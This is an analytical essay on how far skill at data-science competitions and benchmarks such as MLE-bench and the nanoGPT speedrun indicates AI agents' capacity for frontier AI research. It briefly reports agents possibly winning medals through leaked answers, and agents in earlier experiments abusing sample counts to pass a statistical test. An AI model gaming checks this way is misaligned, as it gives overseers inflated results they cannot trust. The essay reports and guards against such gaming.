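# What skill at data-science competitions shows, and does not show, about an AI system's ability to do frontier AI research

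## What a competition sets and what AI research involves

In a data-science competition, an organisation called the host publishes a question and a set of data, and teams build computer models that predict the answers. The best-known site for these competitions is Kaggle, which scores the predictions and ranks the teams. Since 2024, AI developers have used old Kaggle competitions to test AI agents, which are AI models that write and run code on their own over many steps. Agents now do well enough to earn medals on most of the competitions in the most prominent of these tests. Some people read this as an early sign that AI systems will soon do AI research, including the research that leads to their own successors. How good a sign it is depends on how much of a researcher's work a competitor does.

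### One competition from start to finish

In 2024 the research group LMSYS hosted a Kaggle competition to predict votes on its website Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous chatbots, then vote for the answer they prefer or call a tie.

Every team in a Kaggle competition starts from the same package, which *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) lists as a task description, datasets, an evaluation metric, a computing environment and a submission format. In this competition, the data were past conversations. Teams could see the visitors' votes in the training data and had to predict them in the test data. A submission was a file giving the probabilities, for each test conversation, that the first chatbot won, that the second won, and that they tied.

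The metric, the formula that turns a file of predictions into one score, was log loss:

log loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of conversations, and each p is the probability that the team gave to what the visitor actually did. Lower scores are better. A team that was certain and right every time would score 0, while a team that knew nothing and gave each outcome one third would score ln 3, about 1.10. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Giving 1% to the outcome that occurred adds 4.6 to the sum, compared with 1.1 for giving it one third.

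Teams then have weeks or months. They hold back some of the training data, train a model on the remainder, and test it on the part they held back (validation). Then they change something and try again. Much of the skill is in turning raw data into more useful inputs (feature engineering) and combining several models' predictions (ensembling). Teams can upload predictions, often up to five times a day, and Kaggle posts each team's score on a public leaderboard. That score covers only part of the test data. Kaggle holds back the rest until the deadline and uses it for the private leaderboard, which decides the final ranking. Kaggle uses two rankings because a team can tune its model to the public score until the model fits the quirks of that part of the data. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) compared the two leaderboards and found that this happens in practice.

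Medals depend on rank and on the size of the field:

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250–999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams |

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard had 1,688 teams, so gold went down to 13th place and bronze to 168th. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the gold threshold as 0.984. The best teams had therefore covered about a tenth of the distance from a blind guess to perfect prediction. Much of the remaining distance was probably impossible to cover, because two visitors can disagree about the same pair of answers.

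Before the first team signed up, LMSYS had decided that people's votes were worth predicting, built a website to collect them, and made a tie its own outcome. It had also chosen to score predictions by log loss rather than, say, the percentage of correct guesses, so that well-calibrated probabilities would earn credit. LMSYS could have made each of these choices differently, but the competitors had to accept them.

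### Seventy-five old competitions as a test for AI

MLE-bench is OpenAI's attempt to test AI agents on contests like this one. "MLE" stands for machine-learning engineering, the work of building and training models. Chan and colleagues started with the 5,673 finished competitions in Kaggle's public records, excluded those that Kaggle vets less strictly, reviewed the remaining 586 by hand, and kept 75. They rated 22 of these as low in complexity, meaning that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, not counting the time to train models. They rated 38 as medium and 15 as high, with high meaning more than ten hours.

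Chan and colleagues' screening selected 75 competitions that are tidier than Kaggle competitions in general, which are already tidy compared with most real problems. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, they listed their criteria, which included a description specific enough to make the problem solvable, training and test data of the same kind, and a final answer that fits in a simple data file. They also dropped competitions whose grading they could not reproduce.

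Because Kaggle often keeps the test answers private even after a contest ends, the team usually made a new test set from part of the public training data, typically a tenth, and wrote its own grading code. An agent receives the description and the data and has 24 hours on a computer with one GPU, the type of chip used to train AI models. It has to train a separate model that makes the predictions, and it may not write in answers from memory or look up published solutions. A tool checks whether its file has the right format but, unlike Kaggle's public leaderboard, gives no score, so the agent has to judge its predictions by its own validation.

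At the end, the grading code scores the file and compares the score with the original private leaderboard. The agent gets whatever medal a human team with that score would have won. MLE-bench's main metric is the share of attempts that earn any medal. Winning a medal in every competition would be extraordinary for a person, since Chan and colleagues found only nine people on Kaggle with medals in more than 75 competitions.

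The comparison with people is rough because each side has advantages. Human teams had weeks or months, while an agent has a day. But an agent can use models and methods that did not exist when some of these contests ran. The agent's test set is also slightly different.

In October 2024 the best system earned a medal in 16.9% of attempts. It combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. A scaffold is the software that prompts a model, runs its code and keeps its best attempts. *Automating AI Research*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that by February 2026 the best score was 64.4%, from a Google Gemini 3 model in a scaffold with search.

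Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the newest result in *Pro² Agent*. Their system, built at Google and Johns Hopkins University, keeps a list of what seems to be limiting its score and runs experiments to test each item. It matched the best earlier score, 70.7%, in the standard 24 hours and reached 76.0% in 48 hours. They ran it only once at each time limit, and the scores differ by four medals (57 against 53), so the benefit of the second day is uncertain. The system also had a stronger GPU than OpenAI's standard setup and could do research on the web.

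Agents may have won a few of their medals through leaked answers. OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page lists known faults, and in four of the 75 competitions the files given to the agent leak the answers or something close to them. In one, about requests for free pizza, a single field reveals whether the request succeeded. An agent that exploited all four leaks would raise its medal rate by at most about five percentage points. The rise in medal rates from one attempt in six to about three in four is far too large for leaks or luck to explain, though better hardware and scaffolds contributed along with better models.

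### What AI researchers do all day

Frontier AI research is the work of finding and testing ways to build more capable or safer AI systems than exist now. It has no set rules, and until recently nobody had published a detailed list of its tasks. The usual source for such lists is O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations. Its nearest entry is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task listed is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which covers nearly everything such a person might do.

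*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, is a first attempt at a finer breakdown of AI research. It lists more than sixty tasks, which its three writers drew from earlier literature and their own brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning's glossary entry on the project, *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each task is rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0 AI adds nothing, at 3 it does large chunks under close human direction, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The essay describes the ratings as subjective and the list as provisional.

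Run, for example, has three parts: monitoring training runs and evaluations to catch and fix problems as they arise, keeping large computer clusters working and well used, and keeping released models stable and fast for their users.

Epoch AI wanted the list partly as a check on benchmarks. Forecasters tend to extend trends in whatever is easiest to measure, a habit the essay calls "streetlighting". With a list of tasks, a reader can check which parts of the job a rising score covers. Epoch AI did not do this for Kaggle competitions in the essay. The right-hand column below does, based on how competitions work.

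| Category | Examples from frontier research | In a competition |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing a question; deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe | **Host has done it.** Teams choose only among their own ideas for answering the host's question |
| Design | Working out what data and what measure would settle the question | **In part.** The host supplies data and metric; teams design their models and their validation |
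| Build | Writing code for experiments; preparing data | **Yes**, on a small scale |
| Run | Monitoring training; keeping clusters and public services healthy | **In part.** Teams look after their own training runs, and have no cluster or public service to maintain |
| Analyze | Working out what a result means and whether to trust it | **In part.** Teams find out why a model does badly; the metric settles which model is better |
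| Communicate | Writing a memo of the main findings for colleagues | **No.** The entry is a file of predictions |

Build is the only category in the table with an unqualified yes. The share of research that competitions cover could still differ from one-sixth, because the categories vary in size and importance, and nobody has measured how research teams divide their hours among them. If most of the hours go into Build and the everyday parts of Run, competitions cover a large share of the work. Some gaps may also matter less for AI systems than for people. Epoch AI points out that AI systems with other ways of passing on information might never need to write a memo, in which case the empty Communicate row would not matter. Future systems might also make progress in ways that look nothing like current human research, and a list of human tasks would then miss what matters.

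The Analyze row leaves out a large practical difference. When a competition has a fixed score, a failed attempt wastes little besides computing time. Chan and colleagues let o1-preview try each competition eight times and counted a success if any attempt earned a medal, which doubled the share of competitions in which it succeeded. In the 2025 slides they argued that running many attempts and keeping the best is a fair way to work on tasks with automatic metrics. But choosing the best attempt requires a trustworthy score. A researcher with eight unfinished lines of work and no agreed measure has to judge which are promising, and eight more attempts make that harder.

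### What the makers of the test said about it

Chan and colleagues built MLE-bench to understand the risk that automated engineers would speed up AI development faster than people could make the results safe. They suggested that companies use the test within their own safety policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that tracked some version of this risk.

In the limitations section of their paper, they wrote that the tasks do not cover everything AI research requires. The competitions come with clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data and clear metrics, whereas real research "often may not even have a clear problem statement", and finding the data and the metric is part of the problem. They still wrote that the test covers the core skills of preparing large datasets that mix images, text and other material, managing long training runs, and debugging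 models that perform poorly. The slides from 2025 repeat the reservation about coverage and add that agents were not yet solving the hardest competitions, which need novel research.

That last remark is now dated. By early 2026, agents on OpenAI's leaderboard with no known use of leaked answers were winning medals in about four in ten of the high-complexity competitions. But the complexity rating reflects how long a sensible solution takes an engineer, and an agent can win a medal on a long task without a new idea.

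The other statement, in the paper's ethics section, is that a model that can solve a large fraction of MLE-bench "likely possesses the capability to execute many open-ended ...". The paper reports no experiment to support this and does not specify how large the fraction must be. When the best score was 16.9%, the condition was far from met. With scores at 70% or more, it is met on any ordinary reading, and people can now check the prediction.

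The two statements are compatible if "execute" has its usual meaning. A person can be very good at carrying out an open-ended project once someone has given it a direction but poor at finding the direction, and plenty of capable engineers would describe themselves that way. But the ethics section also discusses agents that improve their own training code faster than human researchers could, and an agent doing that without supervision would have to find directions too. Readers of the scores disagree about how much of that ability comes with skill at execution.

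Clark puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, and cites rising scores on MLE-bench as one reason. Clark holds that the field advances mostly through methodical engineering, so agents that master the engineering can already do much of the work. The opposing view starts from the limits that Chan and colleagues set out. It holds that the competition's host does the part of research that is hardest to automate before any agent sees the data, so medals are evidence only about the rest.

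## How competitions are won and how much a rank says about skill

The work that the host leaves to competitors has well-known steps, which winners describe in much the same order. They set up a way to check their own predictions, turn the data into better inputs, train many models, combine them, and choose which predictions to submit for final scoring. These methods are unusually well documented because Kaggle encourages top teams to publish write-ups of their solutions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) collected 4,419 of these write-ups and used a language model to list the techniques in each. The most common included EfficientNet (a neural network for images), LightGBM (a program that builds decision trees), data augmentation (making extra training examples by altering existing ones) and ensembles. Teams also write about what failed, so a mention does not prove that a technique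 helped. The list still gives a fair picture of what teams use, and the most common techniques are standard ones.

### Checking predictions against the right data

A team first needs a reliable way to tell whether a change helped. The public leaderboard is a poor one, so teams rely on their own validation, usually k-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part once. The average of the five scores varies less than any single score.

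The harder job is making the held-back data resemble the hidden test. NVIDIA's *The Kaggle Grandmasters Playbook*, a guide by the company's competition team, recommends copying the structure of the test set. If the test covers later dates, the team should validate on later dates. If it covers new patients, all of one patient's records should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise, as Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) explain in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, the model can learn to recognise the patient instead of the disease, so it scores well in validation but worse on new patients.

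The M5 Forecasting competition shows how much a mismatch can change the rankings. Teams had to forecast daily sales of Walmart products over 28-day periods. Sales had risen from May to June in each of the previous five years, so many top teams multiplied their forecasts by a factor between 1.02 and 1.05, which improved their public scores. But sales did not rise in the June used for the final ranking. Bönisch and Losaria report that some of the public top 100 fell sharply, while teams that had trusted cross-validation and left out the multiplier climbed by 1,000 to 5,000 places.

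Competitors know how much depends on validation. Bönisch and Losaria sorted forum discussions from 418 competitions with prizes of at least $10,000, and the largest topic covered cross-validation, the public and private leaderboards, and feature engineering.

AI agents have the same difficulty, and an experiment at Meta measured its effect. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 MLE-bench competitions. In one version, the agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. Their results stopped improving early, partly because lucky splits looked like progress. Sometimes a bug in an agent's scoring code produced a perfect score, and everything the agent then built on it was wasted. In the other version, the researchers fixed one split at the start, hid its answers, and did the scoring outside the agent's reach. This raised the agents' average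 position on the human leaderboard by 13 percentile points after 24 hours and by 18 after 72 hours. Because people designed the validation in this system, some of the credit for an agent's medals belongs to whoever wrote the scaffold.

### Better inputs and better models

Once teams have a score they can trust, they work on the inputs. Some of this feature engineering is brute force. NVIDIA's team describes joining every pair of a dataset's eight categorical columns to make 28 new ones, so that a model could use combinations of two categories. Competitors can produce thousands of columns this way and keep the ones that improve the validation score, and the team credits this method for first places in two competitions. NVIDIA sells the chips that make this fast, so it has a commercial interest in promoting more experiments, though the wins are real.

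Other features come from thinking about people. Some of the best examples come from the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009 on Netflix's own site. Netflix offered a million dollars to the team that best predicted customers' film ratings, provided it beat the company's own system, Cinematch, by at least 10%. The metric was root mean squared error (RMSE), roughly the typical miss in stars. Cinematch scored 0.9513 and the target was 0.8563. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010) is a finalist's account of the contest. Ratings turned out to be lower on Mondays and higher at weekends. A model that used only the day of the week was useless alone, but it improved a combination of models that had ignored the day. Two members of the winning team, Martin Chabbert and Martin Piotte, who had no formal training in machine learning, got much more out of dates. They reasoned that a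 customer who rates dozens of films in one day is mostly rating from memory, and that some films look better in memory while others look better the night after.

The choice of model is usually more conventional. The standard for data in tables is gradient-boosted trees, in which each small decision tree corrects the mistakes of the trees before it. *Gradient boosting machines and careful pre-processing work best* (2022) surveyed entrants in a competition to predict the energy use of buildings, most of them from the top 5%, and found what its title states. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviewed the top 25 solutions in six forecasting competitions. Statistical time-series models dominated the two Walmart competitions, and boosted trees and neural networks dominated the four later ones. Competitors quickly adopt methods that work, but mostly ones developed elsewhere. Whether agents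 come up with anything new on Kaggle tasks is a separate question.

Teams then tune the chosen models by searching for good settings, such as the maximum tree depth. Tuning backfires when the settings with the best validation score do worse on new data than settings the team had already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs and found that this happened in about 40% of them.

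### The arithmetic of combining models

Almost every top entry combines several models. The simplest way is to average their predictions. In hill climbing, a team starts with its best model and adds others with different weights, keeping each addition only if the validation score improves. In stacking, a second model learns how to combine the predictions of the first ones. Deotte, in *Grandmaster Pro Tip*, describes winning an April 2025 competition to predict how long people listen to podcasts. Deotte trained 500 models, kept 75, trained further models on their outputs, and averaged those. Some of the 75 predicted listening time, and others predicted the fraction of the episode that people finish or the error left by a linear model. The root-mean-square error was 11.54 minutes in cross-validation and 11.44 on the private leaderboard's hidden data, a difference of less than 1%.

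A short calculation explains why this works. Suppose M models make errors that average out to zero, each with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The average of the M predictions then has the error variance

(1/M²) × [M σ² + M(M − 1) r σ²] = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/M]

The first term in the bracket on the left comes from each model's own error, and the second from every pair of models that err together. As M grows, (1 − r)/M approaches zero but r stays, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the models share. With r = 0.8 and M = 5, the bracket on the right is 0.8 + 0.2/5 = 0.84. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by about 8% (√0.84 ≈ 0.917).

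| Correlation of errors (r) | 2 models | 5 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.98 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Finding five models that make different mistakes improves a score more than going from five models to a hundred. *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008) summarizes a paper by the team that won Netflix's first annual progress prize. The team's blend of three results scored 0.8793, 7.6% better than Cinematch. Blending eleven results raised the improvement to 8%, and the full entry, which used 107, reached 8.43%. The team advised looking for substantially different approaches rather than refining one.

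In practice, the correlation between models' errors is often well above 0.8, because much of the error comes from things no model can predict, such as a customer's mood. *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender* lists approximate scores for single methods on the Netflix data, from 0.95 down to 0.88 for the best, and just under 0.87 for a blend. The blend improves on the best single method by a little over 1%, about what the formula gives for many equally good models with r near 0.98.

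A 1% difference is very large on a leaderboard. The Netflix teams measured progress in basis points of 0.0001, so improving a score from 0.88 to 0.87 was a gain of 100. Sill's team once passed several rivals by gaining 13. The team had promised to share two-thirds of the prize among new members in proportion to what they added, which made one basis point worth almost $7,000. In the last month the team trailed by 36, a gap that "felt as wide as the Grand Canyon" to Sill. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) gives the hidden test scores as 0.856704 for the winner and 0.856714 for the runner-up, a difference of a tenth of a basis point. The rules rounded scores to four decimals, so the two teams tied, and the million dollars went to the one that had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

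Ensembling improves scores by many times more than the gaps that separate the leaders, so nobody near the top skips it. A high rank therefore measures some things besides modelling, such as recruiting. Both Netflix finalists were mergers of earlier teams, and Sill's team had about 30 members by the end, having recruited anyone whose predictions improved the blend.

### Picking the final submission, and luck

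A Kaggle team may upload hundreds of files by the deadline, but it can usually nominate only one or two for the final ranking, so a bad choice can lose it a medal. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points when researchers picked an agent's final submission by its true test score instead of its validation score. In the competitions that account for the increase, the agent had already produced a medal-winning file but submitted a different one.

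This step also takes judgment. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) classified the techniques in one entry to a heart-disease competition as mechanistic or creative. It counted five-fold validation, tuning, and producing and averaging many variants of a model as mechanistic. It counted checking whether local and leaderboard scores moved together, before choosing which models to keep, as creative.

The best submission scores highest partly through luck. Suppose a team has 100 submissions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and a test set of 1,000 examples. Because the test set is a random sample, each measured score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If these errors are independent across submissions, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 83%. On new data, that submission would still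 average 80%.

Luck inflates the best score, and this inflation grows slowly with the number of submissions. It averages 1.5 standard errors for the best of 10 and 3.2 for the best of 1,000. A bigger test set reduces it more than limiting submissions does. With 10,000 examples, the best of 100 looks only about one percentage point better than it is. The inflation is also smaller when submissions are similar, because they tend to be lucky on the same examples. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of 0.8, the inflation for the best of 100 falls from 2.5 standard errors to about 1.1.

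### Two studies of leaderboard noise

A large drop from public to private leaderboard score suggests overfitting to the public data. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for such drops in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and found little overfitting. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the trend line of private against public scores was close to the line where the two are equal. Among the top 10% of submissions, which were the most likely to have adapted to the public data, the gaps were usually under one percentage point, even in competitions with tens of thousands of submissions. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets, or public and private data of different kinds. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

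Hambardzumyan and colleagues found something similar with agents. Once they fixed and hid the validation split, choosing the final submission by the scores used in the search worked nearly as well as choosing it by scores on data not used in the search. They concluded that the "overfitting" reported in earlier agents was mostly noise from validation methods that kept changing.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina reached a gloomier result in 2022. In eight Kaggle competitions on medical images, they compared the evaluation noise, measured as the spread of the differences between public and private scores, with the gap between the best model and the one at the top-10% mark. The noise was larger than the gap in five competitions, and in a sixth, scores fell from the public to the private data by more than the gap. Only two had a winner who was clearly better. In a large competition the top-10% mark is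 also the cut-off for bronze, so in most of these contests noise could account for roughly the whole difference in score between the last bronze medal and first place. Their measure overstates the noise in the final ranking because it includes the noise of the public score, which does not affect that ranking. If the two test sets are the same size, it overstates the noise by a factor of about 1.4.

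The two studies are compatible. Roelofs and colleagues asked whether scores were inflated and found that they mostly were not, while Varoquaux and Cheplygina asked whether the differences among good teams were real. A shift of a third of a percentage point is trivial as overfitting, but it can move a team hundreds of places when scores are tightly packed. Roelofs and colleagues give this as their reason for not studying ranks.

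Their data differed as well. The most popular competitions often have very large test sets, while those in medical competitions can be tiny. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) describes a Kaggle brain-imaging competition with 30 people in the public test set and 28 in the private one, where one more correct diagnosis raises private accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A lung-cancer competition had 198 patients in its public test set. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* reports that one participant worked out all of these patients' diagnoses from the five-digit leaderboard scores, and that two of the final top ten had done worse than random guessing on the public data. Large test sets do not remove the problem entirely. *Classifier uncertainty* notes that accuracies on Kaggle sometimes differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point,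 which on 10,000 examples is fewer than ten answers.

A single rank near the top shows that a team is good, but is weak evidence that it is better than the teams ranked near it. Repeated results are much stronger evidence. Nobody wins dozens of medals by luck, and luck affects an average over MLE-bench's 75 competitions much less than it affects a single result. Even so, if the competitions were independent, a medal rate of 70% would have a standard error of about five percentage points, which is too large to rank two agents a few points apart.

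### What would help someone training a frontier model

A frontier model is one very large model that a company trains at great cost and then runs for many users. This changes how useful each competition skill is.

Of the skills used in competitions, careful validation carries over best to frontier research. People who train frontier models compare many versions of a training recipe on the same benchmarks, so the best-of-100 calculation applies to them too. A competitor who has learned to distrust small gains on small test sets, and to ask whether the held-back data resemble the real target, has habits that a lab needs every day. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) examines the Ladder, a type of leaderboard that reveals a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a statistically significant amount. The same rule would work on a lab's internal leaderboard.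 Competitors have the advantage of eventually seeing the private leaderboard and finding out whether their validation was right, while a lab has to decide for itself what its hidden test should resemble.

The part of feature engineering that transfers to AI research is mostly the habit of looking closely at data. Language models learn from raw text, so joining pairs of columns is no use. The nearest equivalent is choosing and cleaning training data, and someone who noticed from ratings that people rate films differently when they do it from memory would probably be good at it. Pseudo-labelling, a related trick, transfers almost unchanged. Competitors use their best model to label unlabelled data and then train on the result. NVIDIA's team compares this to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one, and AI developers use distillation routinely.

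Skill at choosing and tuning models is of some use in frontier research. Expertise in boosted trees helps little with training a language model. Systematic tuning does help with small experiments, but nobody can afford 500 full-size training runs, so a lab has to tune at small scale and judge whether the result will hold at a larger one. Competitions rarely exercise that judgment, and they do little to teach people to find out why something worked. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (2013), a report by the organisers of three early competitions, warns that "a contest is not a controlled experiment". A team that stacks 75 models knows that the stack scored well but may not know which ideas in it mattered, which a researcher needs to know to build on the result.

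Ensembling does a lot to raise a competition rank but helps least in deployed products. Averaging five models takes about five times the computing for every answer, and a company that serves a chatbot to the public pays for that each time someone uses it. Netflix had the same problem on a smaller scale. It did use the 8.43% solution, but MathWorks recounts that it first had to rework a method built for 100 million fixed ratings to handle more than 5 billion, with 4 million new ones arriving each day. Netflix never adopted the blend that won the million dollars. FlowingData (2012) quotes the company as saying that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort", and reports its explanation that its focus had moved on by then.

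Netflix still benefited from the prize. Sill wrote in 2010 that Netflix had built many of the winning entry's techniques into Cinematch, and that customer loyalty had increased. Chabbert and Piotte also built a single model that scored 0.8713, equal to the blend of over 100 models that had won the first progress prize. Sill describes this as reverse-engineering the blend, in which a team looks at what the small models have picked up and designs one model that captures all of it. A frontier lab could likewise use an ensemble temporarily, to find out what its single model has yet to learn.

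## Research tasks that come with a score

Some work in an AI lab resembles a Kaggle competition. If a lab wants to train a model faster or make it better at maths, it can set the goal in advance and use a program to measure the result. Such a job is a scored research task. In open-ended research, the researcher also has to choose the question, decide what evidence to use and define success.

A scored research task usually produces something more useful than a competition does. A Kaggle team submits a file of predictions, while a scored research task produces a better way to train a model, or a faster program, that other people can use. The Muon optimizer came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and developers have since used it to train much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Another example is writing kernels, the code that carries out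 operations such as matrix multiplication on a particular chip. Faster kernels make models cheaper to train and run, and their speed is easy to measure. Clark mentions that Meta uses language models to generate kernels for its own infrastructure.

Someone chooses the question and the metric for these tasks before the agent starts, as a Kaggle host does. The objection that the host has already done the hardest part therefore applies here too. But the remaining work is AI research, and labs pay people to do it.

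### A loop that a script can run

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published a script called autoresearch, in which an AI agent works on the training of a small language model much as a Kaggle competitor works on an entry. The loop has four steps:

1. The agent reads the training code and the results so far, and edits the code.
2. It trains the model with the new code for a short, fixed time.
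3. It reads the score, which is the model's error on text held back from training.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. If not, it restores the previous version. Then it starts again.

A person writes the instructions and chooses the score, and can then leave the agent to work overnight.

The loop works best when runs are quick. If a run takes minutes, an agent can try hundreds of ideas in a few days, so it does not matter much that most of them are bad.

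The score also has to be reliable. A lucky run can mislead the agent, as lucky validation splits misled the agents at Meta, and later edits that really help may still fail to beat the lucky score.

### The optimizer speedrun

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a much larger experiment of this kind from August 2026. The company, which develops AI models and tools, gave agents based on 18 models a task called the nanoGPT speedrun and recorded 153 runs, some lasting more than a week. Each run had eight H200s, which are among NVIDIA's more powerful GPUs, and no internet access.

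The task is to train a language model with 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) until its loss on held-back text falls to 3.28. This is the same log loss as in the Chatbot Arena competition, but the model predicts the next piece of text instead of a visitor's vote. A loss of 3.28 means that the model typically gives about 4% probability to the piece that actually comes next (e^−3.28 ≈ 0.038). The score is the number of training steps this takes. In each step, the model processes a batch of text and adjusts its parameters. In this version of the contest, agents may change only the optimizer (the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments), the training schedule, the starting values and some other settings.

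Prime Intellect designed the scoring to stop lucky runs from counting. To claim a record, an agent has to train its recipe eight times, from random starting points it cannot choose, and the average loss has to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. According to Prime Intellect, a recipe that does no better than 3.28 on average passes this test about one time in a thousand. That makes the 0.00141 margin about 3.1 standard errors, which implies a standard error of about 0.00046 for the eight-run average and a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs. If a single run below 3.28 had been enough, a recipe that averages 3.28 would have passed half the time. Prime Intellect added these rules because agents in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

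The best result came from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726. Prime Intellect summarizes this as 81.7% of the "human record gap", which is easy to misread as 82% of human performance. The calculation is:

- Human improvement: 3,290 − 2,600 = 690 steps
- Fable 5's improvement: 3,290 − 2,726 = 564 steps
- Share of the gap closed: 564 / 690 = 81.7%

Fable 5's recipe needs 17% fewer steps than the starting recipe, and the human recipe needs 21% fewer, so Fable 5's takes about 5% more steps than the human one.

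Both ends of the gap are somewhat uncertain. The starting recipe was accepted on the contest's leaderboard at 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's test. The human figure of 2,600 has not yet been accepted. If the human recipe would also need 40 more steps under Prime Intellect's test, the gap shrinks to 650 steps and Fable 5 closed 87% of it.

The human record also improves quickly. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports an experiment from May, when the human record was 2,990 steps. Two agents did about 10,000 runs between them over two weeks, and one, running Claude Opus 4.7, reached 2,930. Fable 5's result would have been well ahead of the human record in May. By August people had cut another 390 steps, with access to everyone's public entries, which the August agents did not have.

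The table has results for six of the models, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of agent time | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
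| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

The 82% comes from the best run of the best model. The median model closed about a quarter of the gap. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day, and continued only the most promising one. Two runs of the same model typically ended the first day 54 steps apart, so the 35 steps between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point could easily be luck. But both stayed ahead of the other models when Prime Intellect compared results at equal time, equal numbers of experiments or equal amounts of text written.

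Much of the difference between the agents came from the validation skill that Kaggle competitors need. Prime Intellect had given them a slightly high estimate of the noise between training runs. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on the estimate, and these attempts were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, the agent also found that two training runs of the same recipe from the same starting point give slightly different losses, because GPUs are not perfectly repeatable. That difference is much smaller than the difference between runs from different starting points, so an agent that knows this can compare two recipes from one shared starting point and detect small improvements without doing many more training runs.

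Winning medals and doing well in speedruns therefore seem to take some of the same skills. However, none of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect could not tell whether this was a limit of the models or an effect of the contest. It is also not strongly convinced that recipes found this way would work in real model training. Muon is an encouraging precedent, but it is one method among many entries.

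### PostTrainBench

The speedrun agents could change only a small part of the training process. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into one that follows instructions and answers questions. Agents got a small base model, a benchmark to improve it on, one H100 GPU and ten hours. They had internet access but no starter code or training data, so they had to find or make the data and choose the training method themselves. The four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 combinations. The benchmarks covered maths, science, coding, function calling (writing correct commands for other software), creative writing and health advice.

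In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 started with a base model, Gemma-3-4B, that got none of the first 20 coding problems right. The agent found public coding data and wrote a filter to remove anything that overlapped with the test. It then started training on 203,178 examples but misjudged how long this would take, a mistake many Kaggle competitors would recognise. The job timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, and fixed an error caused by a missing configuration file. The model now scored 28.7%, and a last round with 30,000 examples raised this to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

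Rank and colleagues compared the agents' models with the official post-trained versions released by the models' developers. They combined the seven benchmarks into a single score, giving each one a weight proportional to

1 / (official model's score − base model's score)

Closing the whole gap on any one benchmark therefore adds the same amount to the overall score, about 6.2 points. The untrained base models score 7.5 and the official models 51.1, so the average share of the gap that an agent closed is (score − 7.5) / 43.6.

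| System | Score | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 23.2 | 36% |
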